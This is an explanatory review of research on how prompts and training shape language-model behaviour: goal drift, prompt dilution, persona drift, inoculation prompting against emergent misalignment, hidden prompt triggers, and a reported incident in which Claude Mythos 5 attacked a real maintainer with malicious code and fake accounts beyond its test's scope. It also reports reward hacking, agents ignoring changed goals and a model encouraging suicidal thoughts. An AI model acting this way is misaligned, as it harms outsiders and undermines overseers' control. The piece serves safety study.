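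Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, have improved more clearly. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) followed earlier agents over more than 100,000 tokens and found that all of them tended to drift further from their goals under pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the earlier paper's stock-trading simulation with newer models. The system prompt told the agent to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to favour the environment. GPT-4o-mini drifted, but GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other newer models barely drifted over 30 steps.

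Even where drift occurs, it may stop. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that drift in its tests levelled off instead of growing without limit.

### Measuring what remains of a prompt

Different prompts normally lead to different replies, which then affect everything that follows, so behaviour alone can't show how much of a prompt remains inside the network. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) avoids this problem by putting the same passage after different prompts, for example one saying that it was raining in Paris and another that it was snowing. Any difference between the model's activations at the same word of the passage must then come from the prompts.

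Let h(t) and h′(t) be the lists of activations in some layer, t tokens after the two prompts. The prompt offset is the length of the difference between them:

δ(t) = ‖h(t) − h′(t)‖

Xiang averaged the difference over several passages and found that it shrinks roughly as a power law, t^(−α), with α about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first few layers of trained models. Making a passage ten times as long therefore reduces the difference to 20–28% of its earlier size, whereas uniform dilution alone (α = 1) would eventually reduce it to 10%.

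The trained models were Pythia with 160 million, 410 million and one billion weights, and Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion. The passages were at most about 2,000 tokens long. These models are very small by current standards, and Xiang measured the exponents on versions without chat training, so large assistants may have different exponents.

The offset between two unrelated sentences faded at nearly the same rate as the offset between two sentences that differed in one word. A bigger difference between the sentences made the offset larger at the start but didn't make it last longer in proportion.

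Training made the offset fade faster. In untrained networks, α was only about 0.2 to 0.5 beyond the first layers, because the tokens after the prompt absorb some of its information and pass it on to later tokens, a route Xiang calls relay. In Pythia-160m, training had begun to weaken relay within roughly the first billion training tokens.

To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens as the text grew longer, by enough to cancel dilution if attention were uniform. In the last measured layer of trained Pythia-160m, α fell from 0.65 to 0.25. An equally strong boost to a stretch of text just after the prompt lowered α only to 0.53. This is good evidence that dilution causes most of the fading in that model.

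In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline in the model's output probabilities. They had Llama-3.1-8B write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals, then calculated how likely each word would have been if the prompt had asked the model to rate the poem instead of writing it. On their fitted curve, the average difference in probability falls from about 0.04 at the 10th token to 0.02 at the 100th. The difference also shrank in four other models with seven to nine billion weights, but in two of them, Gemma and Qwen, it seemed to be levelling off above the difference that rewording alone produces. A hundred tokens is too few to tell whether the difference would eventually disappear.

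### What the no-hair theorem proves

In physics, the "no-hair" theorem says that a black hole retains only a few properties of the matter that formed it. Xiang proves that a transformer with L layers loses the trace of its prompt in a comparable way, as long as the text after the prompt is held fixed. The offset in the last layer is at most

C·P·(L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

where P is the length of the longer prompt and C depends on the weights. The division by t comes from dilution. The logarithm comes from relay, with one extra power for each layer after the first. For large enough t the division wins, and the bound goes to zero.

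At practical lengths the bound is too loose to be useful. Pythia-160m has 12 layers, so at t = 2,000 the part of the formula that depends on t and L is 19.6¹¹/2,000, or about 80 billion, before multiplying by P and C. C is also very large in trained models because their attention is very uneven. In the early layers of trained Pythia-160m, the largest exponentiated score for a given query is typically more than ten million times the smallest. The theorem therefore neither predicts the measured exponents nor conflicts with them.

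The proof also bounds the prompt's effect on each token separately. Effects that shrink like 1/t could still add up to something substantial over a very long reply, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The proof doesn't apply to models in which each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent ones.

### The text a prompt has already caused

In normal use the model writes the continuation, so a prompt's influence can last through the words the model has already produced. Xiang tested this by letting Pythia-160m and Qwen2.5-0.5B write freely from pairs of prompts, then using a simple classifier to identify which prompt had produced the output from a few words of it. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a different genre. It could still identify the prompt's language 84% of the time for Pythia and 81% for Qwen, where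 chance is 50%.

Language lasted because the prompt made the opening words French, and French words make more French likely. When the same passage followed each prompt, the trace of a French prompt in the activations faded about as fast as the trace of a changed word, so the activations had not preserved the language specially. The language could still change by chance. In Qwen, between 4 and 11 of the 32 texts per scene switched, mostly to Chinese, which the model is more likely to produce. The test used only three scenes.

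This second route may help explain why Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw personas last longer in interviews about the character than in conversations about recipes and travel. Each interview answer gives the model another example of the character, while a shortbread recipe shows very little of the character.

An instruction may therefore keep affecting behaviour for a while after it is deleted, or even reversed. Menon and colleagues ran the trading agent for 15 steps with the goal of maximising profit, then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit for the remaining ten steps. Their earlier trades were still in the context and outweighed the new instruction. The version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

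The same mechanism can spread a mistake from one model to another. When newer agents took over a simulation in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted from its goal, several continued its drift, although the same models had kept to the goal when they started from scratch. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

### Do trained defaults drift too?

A trained default has no prompt text to dilute, but the conversation can still elicit different behaviour. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues studied this in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B without a system prompt.

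They recorded each model's average activations while it behaved normally, as an assistant, and while it played roles such as a bard, a ghost or a hermit. They subtracted the role-play average from the assistant average to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis. They then measured how far along this axis each reply lay in conversations of up to 15 turns, with another AI model playing the user.

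The models stayed close to their default in conversations about coding and writing. They moved well away from it when the user was emotionally distressed or pressed them about their nature. In one conversation, Llama drifted until it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

This drift seems to be a different process from dilution. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply lay on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the one before. Coding conversations drifted less than emotional ones, which would not be expected if length alone weakened the default. The influence of the latest message also suggests that returning to practical questions would restore much of the default assistant behaviour.

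*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes one explanation for this kind of drift. Training only partly defines the assistant's character, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training data. On this view, when two models talk without a human, the character settles into whichever mode training reinforced most.

*DIAL* (2026) gives further evidence that dilution is not the only cause. Its method steers a model towards a chosen concept at every token, so the steering doesn't compete for attention with a growing context. The concept still weakened over ten turns, though it lasted better than a prompt given once. The method was trained only on single replies, which may partly explain the weakening.

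Lu and colleagues limited drift with activation capping, which sets a minimum for the activations along the Assistant Axis. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum, each capped layer replaces its activations h with

h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

If the minimum τ is 5, a reply whose component along the axis is 2 is raised by 3, while one at 7 stays unchanged. On prompts designed to draw out harmful replies by changing the persona, this method cut harmful replies by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability. For conversations that drifted without such prompts, the evidence is limited to a handful of case studies.

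### Keeping an instruction in force

Repeating the instruction is the simplest remedy for a fading prompt. *Drift No More?* found that reminders at turns 4 and 7 reduced drift. Li and colleagues inserted the system prompt again before user messages. This worked particularly well late in the conversation, but the copies took up a substantial part of the context.

Software can also store standing instructions separately from the rest of the conversation, so they stay available when it selects which older messages to show the model. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes such a system. Removing the separate store reduced the system's score for following instructions from 8.18 to 1.95.

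Other methods strengthen the prompt while the model runs. Classifier-free guidance runs the model twice for every token, with and without the system prompt, and exaggerates the difference between the two sets of probabilities. Li and colleagues found that it worked very well in the first round but poorly in later ones. Their own method, split-softmax, raises the prompt's share of attention to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, a share of 4% becomes 20%, and the other tokens' shares shrink proportionally to total 80%. Split-softmax kept LLaMA2-chat-70B closer to its instructions, especially early on. Every method they tried lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test, and stronger settings lowered it more.

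Xiang's boost has similar drawbacks. At half strength on Pythia-160m, it lowered α in the last measured layer from 0.65 to 0.48 and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2.6%. At full strength, it raised perplexity by 16%. When Xiang told a chat version of Qwen2.5-0.5B to answer only in French and made it write 2,048 tokens, the half-strength boost raised the share of replies entirely in French from 31% to 94%.

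The extra attention can also make a model talk about its instructions. In the 1.5-billion-weight version, the share of replies whose second half discussed the instruction rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%, partly because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended. In more natural eight-turn conversations, the boost did not increase such discussion in the later replies. The share of conversations that stayed in French throughout rose from 78% to 84% with a weak boost and 91% with a stronger one, but with only 32 conversations per setting, these gains could be due to chance. Adjusting the boost for length added little, since a constant boost of the same average strength did about as well.

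## Trained behaviour that only some prompts bring out

The Gaperon models switch to French after a Latin phrase because their developers planted that cue on purpose. A behaviour can also become tied to a cue by accident if its training examples share a topic, a format or a system prompt that ordinary conversations lack. A tester who doesn't know about the shared feature may never include it in a test prompt.

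### How a fixed instruction becomes a switch

Suppose the log-odds of a French reply are b + w·s, where s is 1 if the system prompt contains a certain sentence and 0 if it doesn't. Then b is the model's default log-odds without the sentence, and w is the sentence's effect. If every training example contains the sentence, s is always 1, so gradient descent changes b and w by equal amounts.

Start with a 1% chance of French (b = −4.6) and train on French replies until the chance is 99%, which needs a total of 4.6:

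| Sentence present in training | b afterwards | w afterwards | French with the sentence | French without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | – | – | 99% |
| An irrelevant fact | 0 | 4.6 | 99% | 50% |
| "Answer in French" | −3.45 | 8.05 | 99% | 3% |

The irrelevant fact starts with w at 0, so training has to raise the total by 9.2, and half of that goes into b, the default. "Answer in French" might start with w at 6.9, which already makes French 91% likely, so training adds only 1.15 each to w and b. A test without the sentence measures only b, so it would find almost no French in the model trained with "Answer in French".

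Real networks can respond to much subtler cues. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The other recipes were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no harmful answers to a standard set of questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were harmful.

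The effect was larger with insecure code, which is known to cause emergent misalignment. After GPT-4o was trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary chats, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the examples. A system prompt asking for answers formatted as a Python string raised this to 25%. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, 22.3% of answers were misaligned under the same prompt.

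### Requesting a trait to keep it out of the default

Inoculation prompting uses this effect deliberately. When training examples show an unwanted trait, the developer puts an instruction to show that trait in those examples, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues used this method in the French and Spanish experiment described earlier. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. After training with "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example, the model still answered in English but often used capitals.

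The same method worked against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, on reward hacking, and on unpopular tastes in art and music. In all three cases, adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced misalignment on other subjects. The models still showed the narrow behaviour they were trained on when the instruction was removed. For insecure code, a control prompt with similar wording but no mention of errors did not help.

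Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on reward hacking, misleading patterns in restaurant reviews, sycophancy and toxic replies. The more strongly an instruction brought out a trait before training, the better it usually prevented that trait afterwards, as the example with b and w predicts. The correlations were 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the base model didn't follow the instructions at all, so their strength could not predict the result.

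Small changes in wording could matter a lot. In the sycophancy test, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Reducing sycophancy may also not be enough, since a good assistant has to correct the user's mistake. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected it.

AI companies already use the method. Dubiński and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which the method cut emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% during reinforcement learning. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used it in some high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

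### Shifting behaviour in either direction

If inoculation works by making the training data less surprising, training with an instruction that asks for more of a trait than the data shows should reduce the trait, and asking for less should increase it. Researchers tested this with the length of GPT-4.1's replies. They called the effect "window shifting" because training moved the whole range of lengths the model produced under different prompts.

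When the training replies were a quarter as long as those the instruction would normally produce, training roughly halved the length of the model's replies. When the instruction asked for replies shorter than those in the data, training tended to make the model's replies longer. The same training data could therefore shorten or lengthen the model's replies, depending on the instruction.

A gate alone would not explain this reversal, because it could stop training from affecting replies to other prompts but would not push those replies in the opposite direction. In the example with b and w, the reversal happens because training lowers both numbers when an instruction makes a trait more common than it is in the data.

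In the experiments, the effect was also strongest under the training instruction and weaker under very different ones, which suggests a gate. The experiments did not produce a better way to strengthen a wanted behaviour. Asking for long replies while training on short ones cut the model's shortest replies by 19%, compared with 20.1% for training with no instruction, and made the model worse at following instructions about length. In a further experiment on reward hacking, the choice of training instruction made little difference.

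### Is the trait still there?

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, by Riché and Warncke (2026), argues that part of inoculation prompting's apparent success comes from testing models with a different prompt from the one used in training. They use "conditionalisation" to mean that a model learns to show a trait only in contexts with a particular feature. Any fixed sentence in the training prompts can cause this, and it can affect both wanted and unwanted traits.

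Researchers repeated or extended seven earlier experiments. In one, they trained a model on replies that were both French and playful, with an instruction asking for playfulness, and the model afterwards showed less of both traits. Irrelevant sentences also suppressed some traits. Using thousands of rewordings of the instruction restored most of the French and only slightly increased the playfulness. But in several other experiments, rewording also brought back much of the unwanted trait.

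Riché and Warncke couldn't determine how much of inoculation's effect comes from conditionalisation, and it varied a lot between experiments. In their version of the test with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant sentences didn't suppress either trait. They ran each condition only once.

Tan and colleagues had earlier found that their inoculated models could become misaligned again when a system prompt said "You write secure code". Dubiński and colleagues found more of these unexpected triggers. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that normally make it take on the persona of Hitler when questions come in a certain format. After ordinary training, it identified as Hitler in 31% of tests. When they trained it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most versions of the model almost never did so without a system prompt.

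Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in a substantial share of replies, despite meaning the opposite. The results varied widely between training runs. After training with a different inoculation instruction, only prompts very similar to it brought out the trained behaviour.

Misalignment also depends on whose replies the model trains on and whether they include reasoning. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions. Under the original instruction, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after it trained on another model's replies, and 11.6% after it trained on its own. Training on its own replies also eliminated misalignment under two similar prompts. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under the original instruction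 was 18.4% in the basic version and 3.1% when the training replies included written reasoning. Anthropic's reinforcement learning used both the model's own replies and reasoning, which may be why it worked so well, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

### Looking inside an inoculated model

An experiment from August 2026 examined the activations of inoculated models for signs of the missing trait. It used versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fine-tuned on bad medical advice, with different system prompts during training. These are the shares of misaligned answers on 41 questions that had nothing to do with medicine, with the training prompt removed:

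| Training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.7% |
| Bad advice, no added prompt | 37.4% |
| Bad advice, "You are a malicious, evil assistant" | 3.6% |
| Bad advice, irrelevant facts | 14.3% |

As in the French example, the irrelevant facts, such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all", suppressed misalignment less than the relevant instruction did.

The experimenter subtracted the original model's average activations from those of the openly misaligned model to get a direction associated with misalignment. Removing this direction from the misaligned model's activations eliminated most of its bad answers. When the inoculated models ran without their training prompts, their activations were no further along this direction than those of a model trained on correct medical advice. Restoring the prompts moved their activations about halfway from that model's towards the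 openly misaligned model's.

The model inoculated with the "evil" prompt also retained what it had learned from the bad medical advice in its training data. A judge scored how closely each model's answers to new medical questions matched that advice, from 0 to 1. The inoculated model scored 0.05 without the prompt and 0.79 with it, slightly above the 0.77 of the model trained without a prompt. Tan and colleagues had found that the narrow behaviour remained without the instruction, so how much of the narrow behaviour comes to depend on the prompt seems to vary between experiments.

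### How much the remaining switch matters

Inoculation can still be very useful, as it was for Jose and Stastny's reward-hacking models, because most conversations never contain the prompt that triggers the behaviour. If that prompt is an explicit request for evil behaviour, it may not give an attacker anything they couldn't already get from the original model. In the August experiment, the inoculated model gave misaligned answers to 36.8% of a smaller set of questions when the "evil" prompt was restored, compared with 39.7% for the original model under the same prompt.

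The argument against relying on a prompt to control when trained behaviour appears is that developers may not know which prompts bring it out. The model trained with irrelevant facts also gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was a fact it had never seen in training. With "Venus rotates in the opposite direction" as the system prompt, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's 765 answers. System prompts in real products contain many factual statements, so ordinary use could bring out this kind of behaviour.

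These results suggest that inoculation can change a model's default behaviour, especially when the instruction describes the unwanted trait, but they don't show that it removes the trait. The August experiment used one fairly small model, one dataset and few alternative prompts, so it can't show that training with a relevant instruction always makes the trait's remaining response to prompts harmless.

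### Making the gate harder to open

In the example with b and w, a model trained only with the sentence present never learns what to do without it. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, added examples to teach this. Most of their data showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together, with an instruction requesting the unwanted one. The added examples were a small, clean set that showed only the wanted trait, paired with varied ordinary prompts.

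The researchers repeated the clean examples, which were 5% of the data, until they made up 25% of training. Across six experiments, this reduced the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts and preserved more of the wanted one than standard inoculation did. Bad examples accidentally included in the clean set made the unwanted trait more common. The model could still produce the unwanted trait when asked for it directly.

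Africa and Holmes tried to prevent this by replacing the English instruction with an invented token that users cannot type. They first trained the token to represent the unwanted trait, with the rest of the model frozen. They then used it as the system prompt during fine-tuning and deleted it before testing. In tests on a Qwen model fine-tuned on reckless sports advice, typing an English description of the trait produced misaligned answers 32% of the time if the model had been trained with the method of Dymkiewicz and colleagues, and 0.1% of the time if it had been trained with the deleted token.

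The trait was still in the weights, so an attacker with access to them could search for strings that had a similar effect to the missing token. These searches brought back much of the trait in a Gemma model and some of it in an OLMo model, but failed on Qwen. The method also did not prevent sycophancy or harassment.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) first gave an invented token its meaning by training a base model on documents about AIs that misbehave only in a "quarantine" mode. They then taught the model to give risky advice in that mode. Outside it, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model not trained on the documents. Prompts resembling those used in training could reactivate the behaviour even without the token. Ordinary inoculation prompting worked better overall. The results came from a model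 with 120 billion weights and did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion.

*Inoculation Adapters*, by Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), replaces the inoculation prompt with a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. The developer trains this adapter to show the unwanted trait, freezes it, and trains a second adapter on the main task. Because the first adapter already supplies the trait, training pushes the second less towards learning it. The developer then removes the first adapter. The method left fewer and weaker unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting. It also worked for traits that a prompt couldn't bring out, such as writing in an unfamiliar cipher. However, its simplest version retained less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did.

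### When one behaviour brings out another

A prompt can also bring out a trained behaviour by asking for something else. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated behaviours. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. Another, Quanquer, is interested in quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. The third, Acaciawl, loves owls and acacia trees.

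After this training, the models showed neither behaviour by default. The researchers then wrote system prompts that asked for one behaviour and did not mention the other. These are the shares of responses that showed the unrequested behaviour:

| Requested behaviour | Unrequested behaviour | With the documents | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love of owls | Love of acacia trees | 56% | 0% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics | Wanting to conquer humanity | 47% | 0% |
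| Rubber-duck explanations | Discouraging friendships | 45% | 0% |

In the Bayesian account, the prompt is evidence for a character, so the model also shows that character's other traits. Fine-tuning on the requested behaviour had a similar effect, producing the other behaviour in 23–93% of responses across two models. Fine-tuning on a similar behaviour, such as an interest in chemistry, produced the other behaviour in at most 10%.

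Couplings could also form a chain. Hahm and colleagues added documents about another character, who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. They then fine-tuned the model only on rubber-duck explanations, and it recommended whisky in 64% of responses. No document had linked the two behaviours, so a developer who searched the training data for texts containing both would find none.

Some of these links were unusually explicit in the documents. According to the instructions for generating the Acaciawl documents, anyone who preferred an animal other than an owl would also prefer a different tree. Stating the link so directly may have strengthened the coupling and helped make it selective. Hahm and colleagues haven't tested whether similar couplings form in the much more varied text of ordinary pretraining.

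### Telling the cases apart from outside

Ducky's advice about friends would fool a tester who only deleted the prompt, so the tester also has to give the same prompt to the model from before the training. The table shows how often the bad behaviour appeared in three cases:

| Prompt | Trained model, without it | Trained model, with it | Earlier model, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant" | 0% | 36.8% | 39.7% |
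| An irrelevant fact used in training | 0.4% | 22.6% | 0.2% |
| A request for rubber-duck explanations | 0% | 45% | 0% |

The model responds to the "evil" prompt as strongly before the training as after it, so the prompt is enough to explain that behaviour. The other two prompts bring out the behaviour only after the training, which is evidence that the training instilled a behaviour that appears only with certain prompts.

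A strong prompt can hide what the weights contribute, so equal scores with the "evil" prompt don't show that the training had no lasting effect. The same inoculated model gave much worse medical advice when the prompt was restored, and its activations changed too.

Testers can find out which feature of a prompt triggers a trained behaviour by rewording the prompt. They can keep the meaning and change the words, keep most of the words and reverse the meaning, or keep only the form. In the August experiment, new facts triggered the behaviour in the model trained with irrelevant facts, and so did the opposite of a fact from its training. The instruction "Respond using complete sentences only" had almost no effect. This suggests that the trigger was the form of a factual statement, though one instruction is too few to be sure.

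No finite set of prompts can rule out trained behaviour that some untested prompt would bring out. Even for a tested prompt, no bad answers in 765 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 0.4%, which could mean thousands of bad answers in a million conversations. Comparing the model with an earlier version also requires access to that version, which outside testers often lack. If the earlier version already had the trained behaviour, both versions would respond alike, and the tester might mistake the behaviour for an ordinary effect of the prompt.

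### Telling them apart from inside

A tester with access to a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can compare the two versions' activations on the same text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this for 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Some of the models had been trained to state false facts or give bad advice, and others to play a word game or express a love of cats.

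They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts, and at each of the first five tokens they averaged

δ = h_after − h_before

where h is the list of activations in the middle layer. They then translated δ into related words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and a request for a joke about a barista produced a text about baking cakes.

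An AI agent based on GPT-5 was given these activation results and asked to work out what each model had been trained on. With at most five test prompts, it identified the general subject or aim for 91% of the models. An agent without the activation results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The traces seem to come from overfitting. All the training examples shared a subject, so the models could reduce their errors by representing that subject all the time. Removing the trace made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, but it made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text.

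Minder and colleagues warn that these narrowly trained models may be unrealistic test cases for research on detecting hidden behaviour. Mixing in one ordinary text for every ten training documents substantially weakened the traces, and the agents no longer did well when the numbers were equal. Fine-tuning a base model into a general chat assistant left few or no traces. A detection method that works on narrowly trained models could therefore fail on a commercial assistant, whose training is much more varied, and the absence of a readable trace is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour.

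Finding a trace also doesn't establish what the model will do. The trace may show that training involved medicine, but not whether the advice was good or bad, or which prompt brings out the behaviour. In the August experiment, training on correct medical advice moved the model 61% of the way from the original towards the misaligned version along the supposed misalignment direction, yet the model still behaved normally. A fair comparison therefore requires a model trained on harmless examples of the same subject. It also requires the right prompt, because the inoculated models' activations looked no more misaligned than the harmless model's until the experimenter restored the prompts used in their training.

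## Can a prompt remove behaviour that training put in?

A developer may try to fix a trained model's unwanted behaviour by adding a sentence to the system prompt, which costs far less than more training. The sentence can only suppress the behaviour, as with the French-trained assistant told to answer in English, because it doesn't change the weights. A prompt used during training, as in context distillation or inoculation prompting, can help the training change the weights.

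Only experiments can show how reliably a prompt suppresses a behaviour. Results so far range from complete suppression to no effect.

### Reversing a fine-tuned persona with examples

In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues used text in the context both to give a model a persona and to remove one. "Weird generalisation" means that a narrow set of harmless examples changes a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects.

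In one experiment, Llama 3.3 70B received questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life in its context, without any fine-tuning. Each answer was harmless by itself, such as one about being born in Austria near the German border. With about six of these facts, the model identified as Hitler half the time, and by about ten it had clearly switched to that identity. Another model rated its alignment from 0 to 100. The score fell from about 92 to about 53 on five unrelated questions, and from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38.

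The method failed with lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the examples have to point to a character the model already knows well from pretraining.

They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 of the Hitler facts and tried to reverse the result. This time they filled the context with ordinary assistant answers, such as one explaining that an AI has no physical form and so doesn't wear glasses. After two epochs (passes through the training data), the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and the assistant answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment. After five epochs, it identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and the same kind of answers recovered only 14%. For example, if fine-tuning had lowered a model's alignment score from 90 to 40, the answers would raise it to 74 at the first recovery rate and 47 at the second.

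At the first two epochs, adding only four or eight assistant answers made the model more likely to identify as Hitler. Berczi and colleagues think the question-and-answer format triggered the trained behaviour by resembling the fine-tuning data, before the content of the answers could counteract it.

They also suggest that, after enough training, text in the context no longer shifts the persona. But the later model may have needed many more examples. On the Bayesian account, a persona with a probability of 71% has log-odds of 0.9, and one with a probability of 99% has log-odds of 4.6. If every assistant answer counted equally as evidence, the later model would need about five times as many answers to reach even odds. If the evidence grew only with the square root of the number of answers, it would need about 26 times as many.

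Berczi and colleagues trained another version of GPT-4.1 to take on the persona only when a question carried certain tags. With the tags present, it identified as Hitler 60% of the time. Putting assistant answers with the same tags in the prompt brought this down to zero, while answers without the tags raised it to 72%. If each figure comes from 100 replies, as in the main tests, chance could explain the rise but not the fall to zero. A developer who doesn't know about the tags would probably write answers without them, and so leave the persona in place.

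### Telling an agent that its target is real

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. It submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs.

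During the attack, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise, so it might have stopped if its context had made clear that they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident with simulated tools and no internet access.

Agents on long tasks often replace their history with a summary to save context space. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the model was on the live internet, that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, and that the attack would affect real people. In some runs the model then continued its task for up to 50 turns, and in others the researchers asked it directly about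 the maintainer.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet its attack rate didn't fall. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every one of 25 runs. (This count includes runs in which it only prepared the next step.)

Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked under conditions in which, when asked, they called the attack harmful. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, possibly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

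They then added a section to the summary that told Mythos 5 not to attack and to undo what it had already done. The model continued attacking in three of 25 runs.

### A trained disposition or a failure to apply an instruction?

The 16 clarifications were mostly facts, from which the model had to infer that it should stop. The summary also still listed the attack among its next steps, so the context gave the model reasons both to stop and to continue. A direct prohibition cut the attacks from 25 of 25 runs to three, which suggests that much of the problem was a failure to act on information the model had. Zhu and Yuan found a similar failure in ordinary conversations, where models often broke rules they could still state.

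Three attacks in 25 runs is still a high failure rate for an explicit order. At 12%, ten runs would include at least one attack about 72% of the time, although with only 25 runs to go on, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues note that developers would normally put such limits in the system prompt or the user's message. Limits placed there might work better than a line in a summary, but they weren't tested in the replay.

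A failure to apply information doesn't explain the model's reasoning, though. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that the person was simulated. In 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, though many human programmers' projects have one. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them favoured the conclusion that would allow the attack. A merely careless model should have made some mistakes in the other direction.

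The bias also grew during the attack, with Mythos 5 answering more often that the maintainer was simulated the longer it continued. Claude Opus 5 reviewed what the tools had returned in those 25 runs and judged that in 18 of them the new evidence suggested the maintainer was real.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model complete its task, whether or not the evidence supported them. They acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect, because they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

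Comparing models gives some further evidence that the disposition is trained. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. Both models received the same starting prompts, so the difference must come from the models. But it may not reflect better values, since the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs.

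The two explanations are compatible, since a trained tendency to finish the task could be why the model didn't act on facts it could state when asked. This seems the most likely reading, but confirming it would require testing a version of Mythos 5 from before the relevant training, starting from the same summary.

### Telling a model not to use what it knows

It is harder to check whether a prompt has suppressed knowledge than whether it has suppressed an action, because a model can use a fact without mentioning it. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* tests prompts that tell a model to answer as if its knowledge ended on an earlier date. Researchers want such a cutoff so that they can test a model's forecasts of past events without the model drawing on what it has already read about them.

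*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) used three kinds of question:

| What the model has to ignore | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A fact the question asks for | Who is the US president, as of 2022? | 82.5% |
| A newer meaning of a word | What does "TikTok" mean, as of about 2010? | 70.0% |
| An event that affects the answer | When will the Tokyo Olympics take place, as of 2018? | 19.2% |

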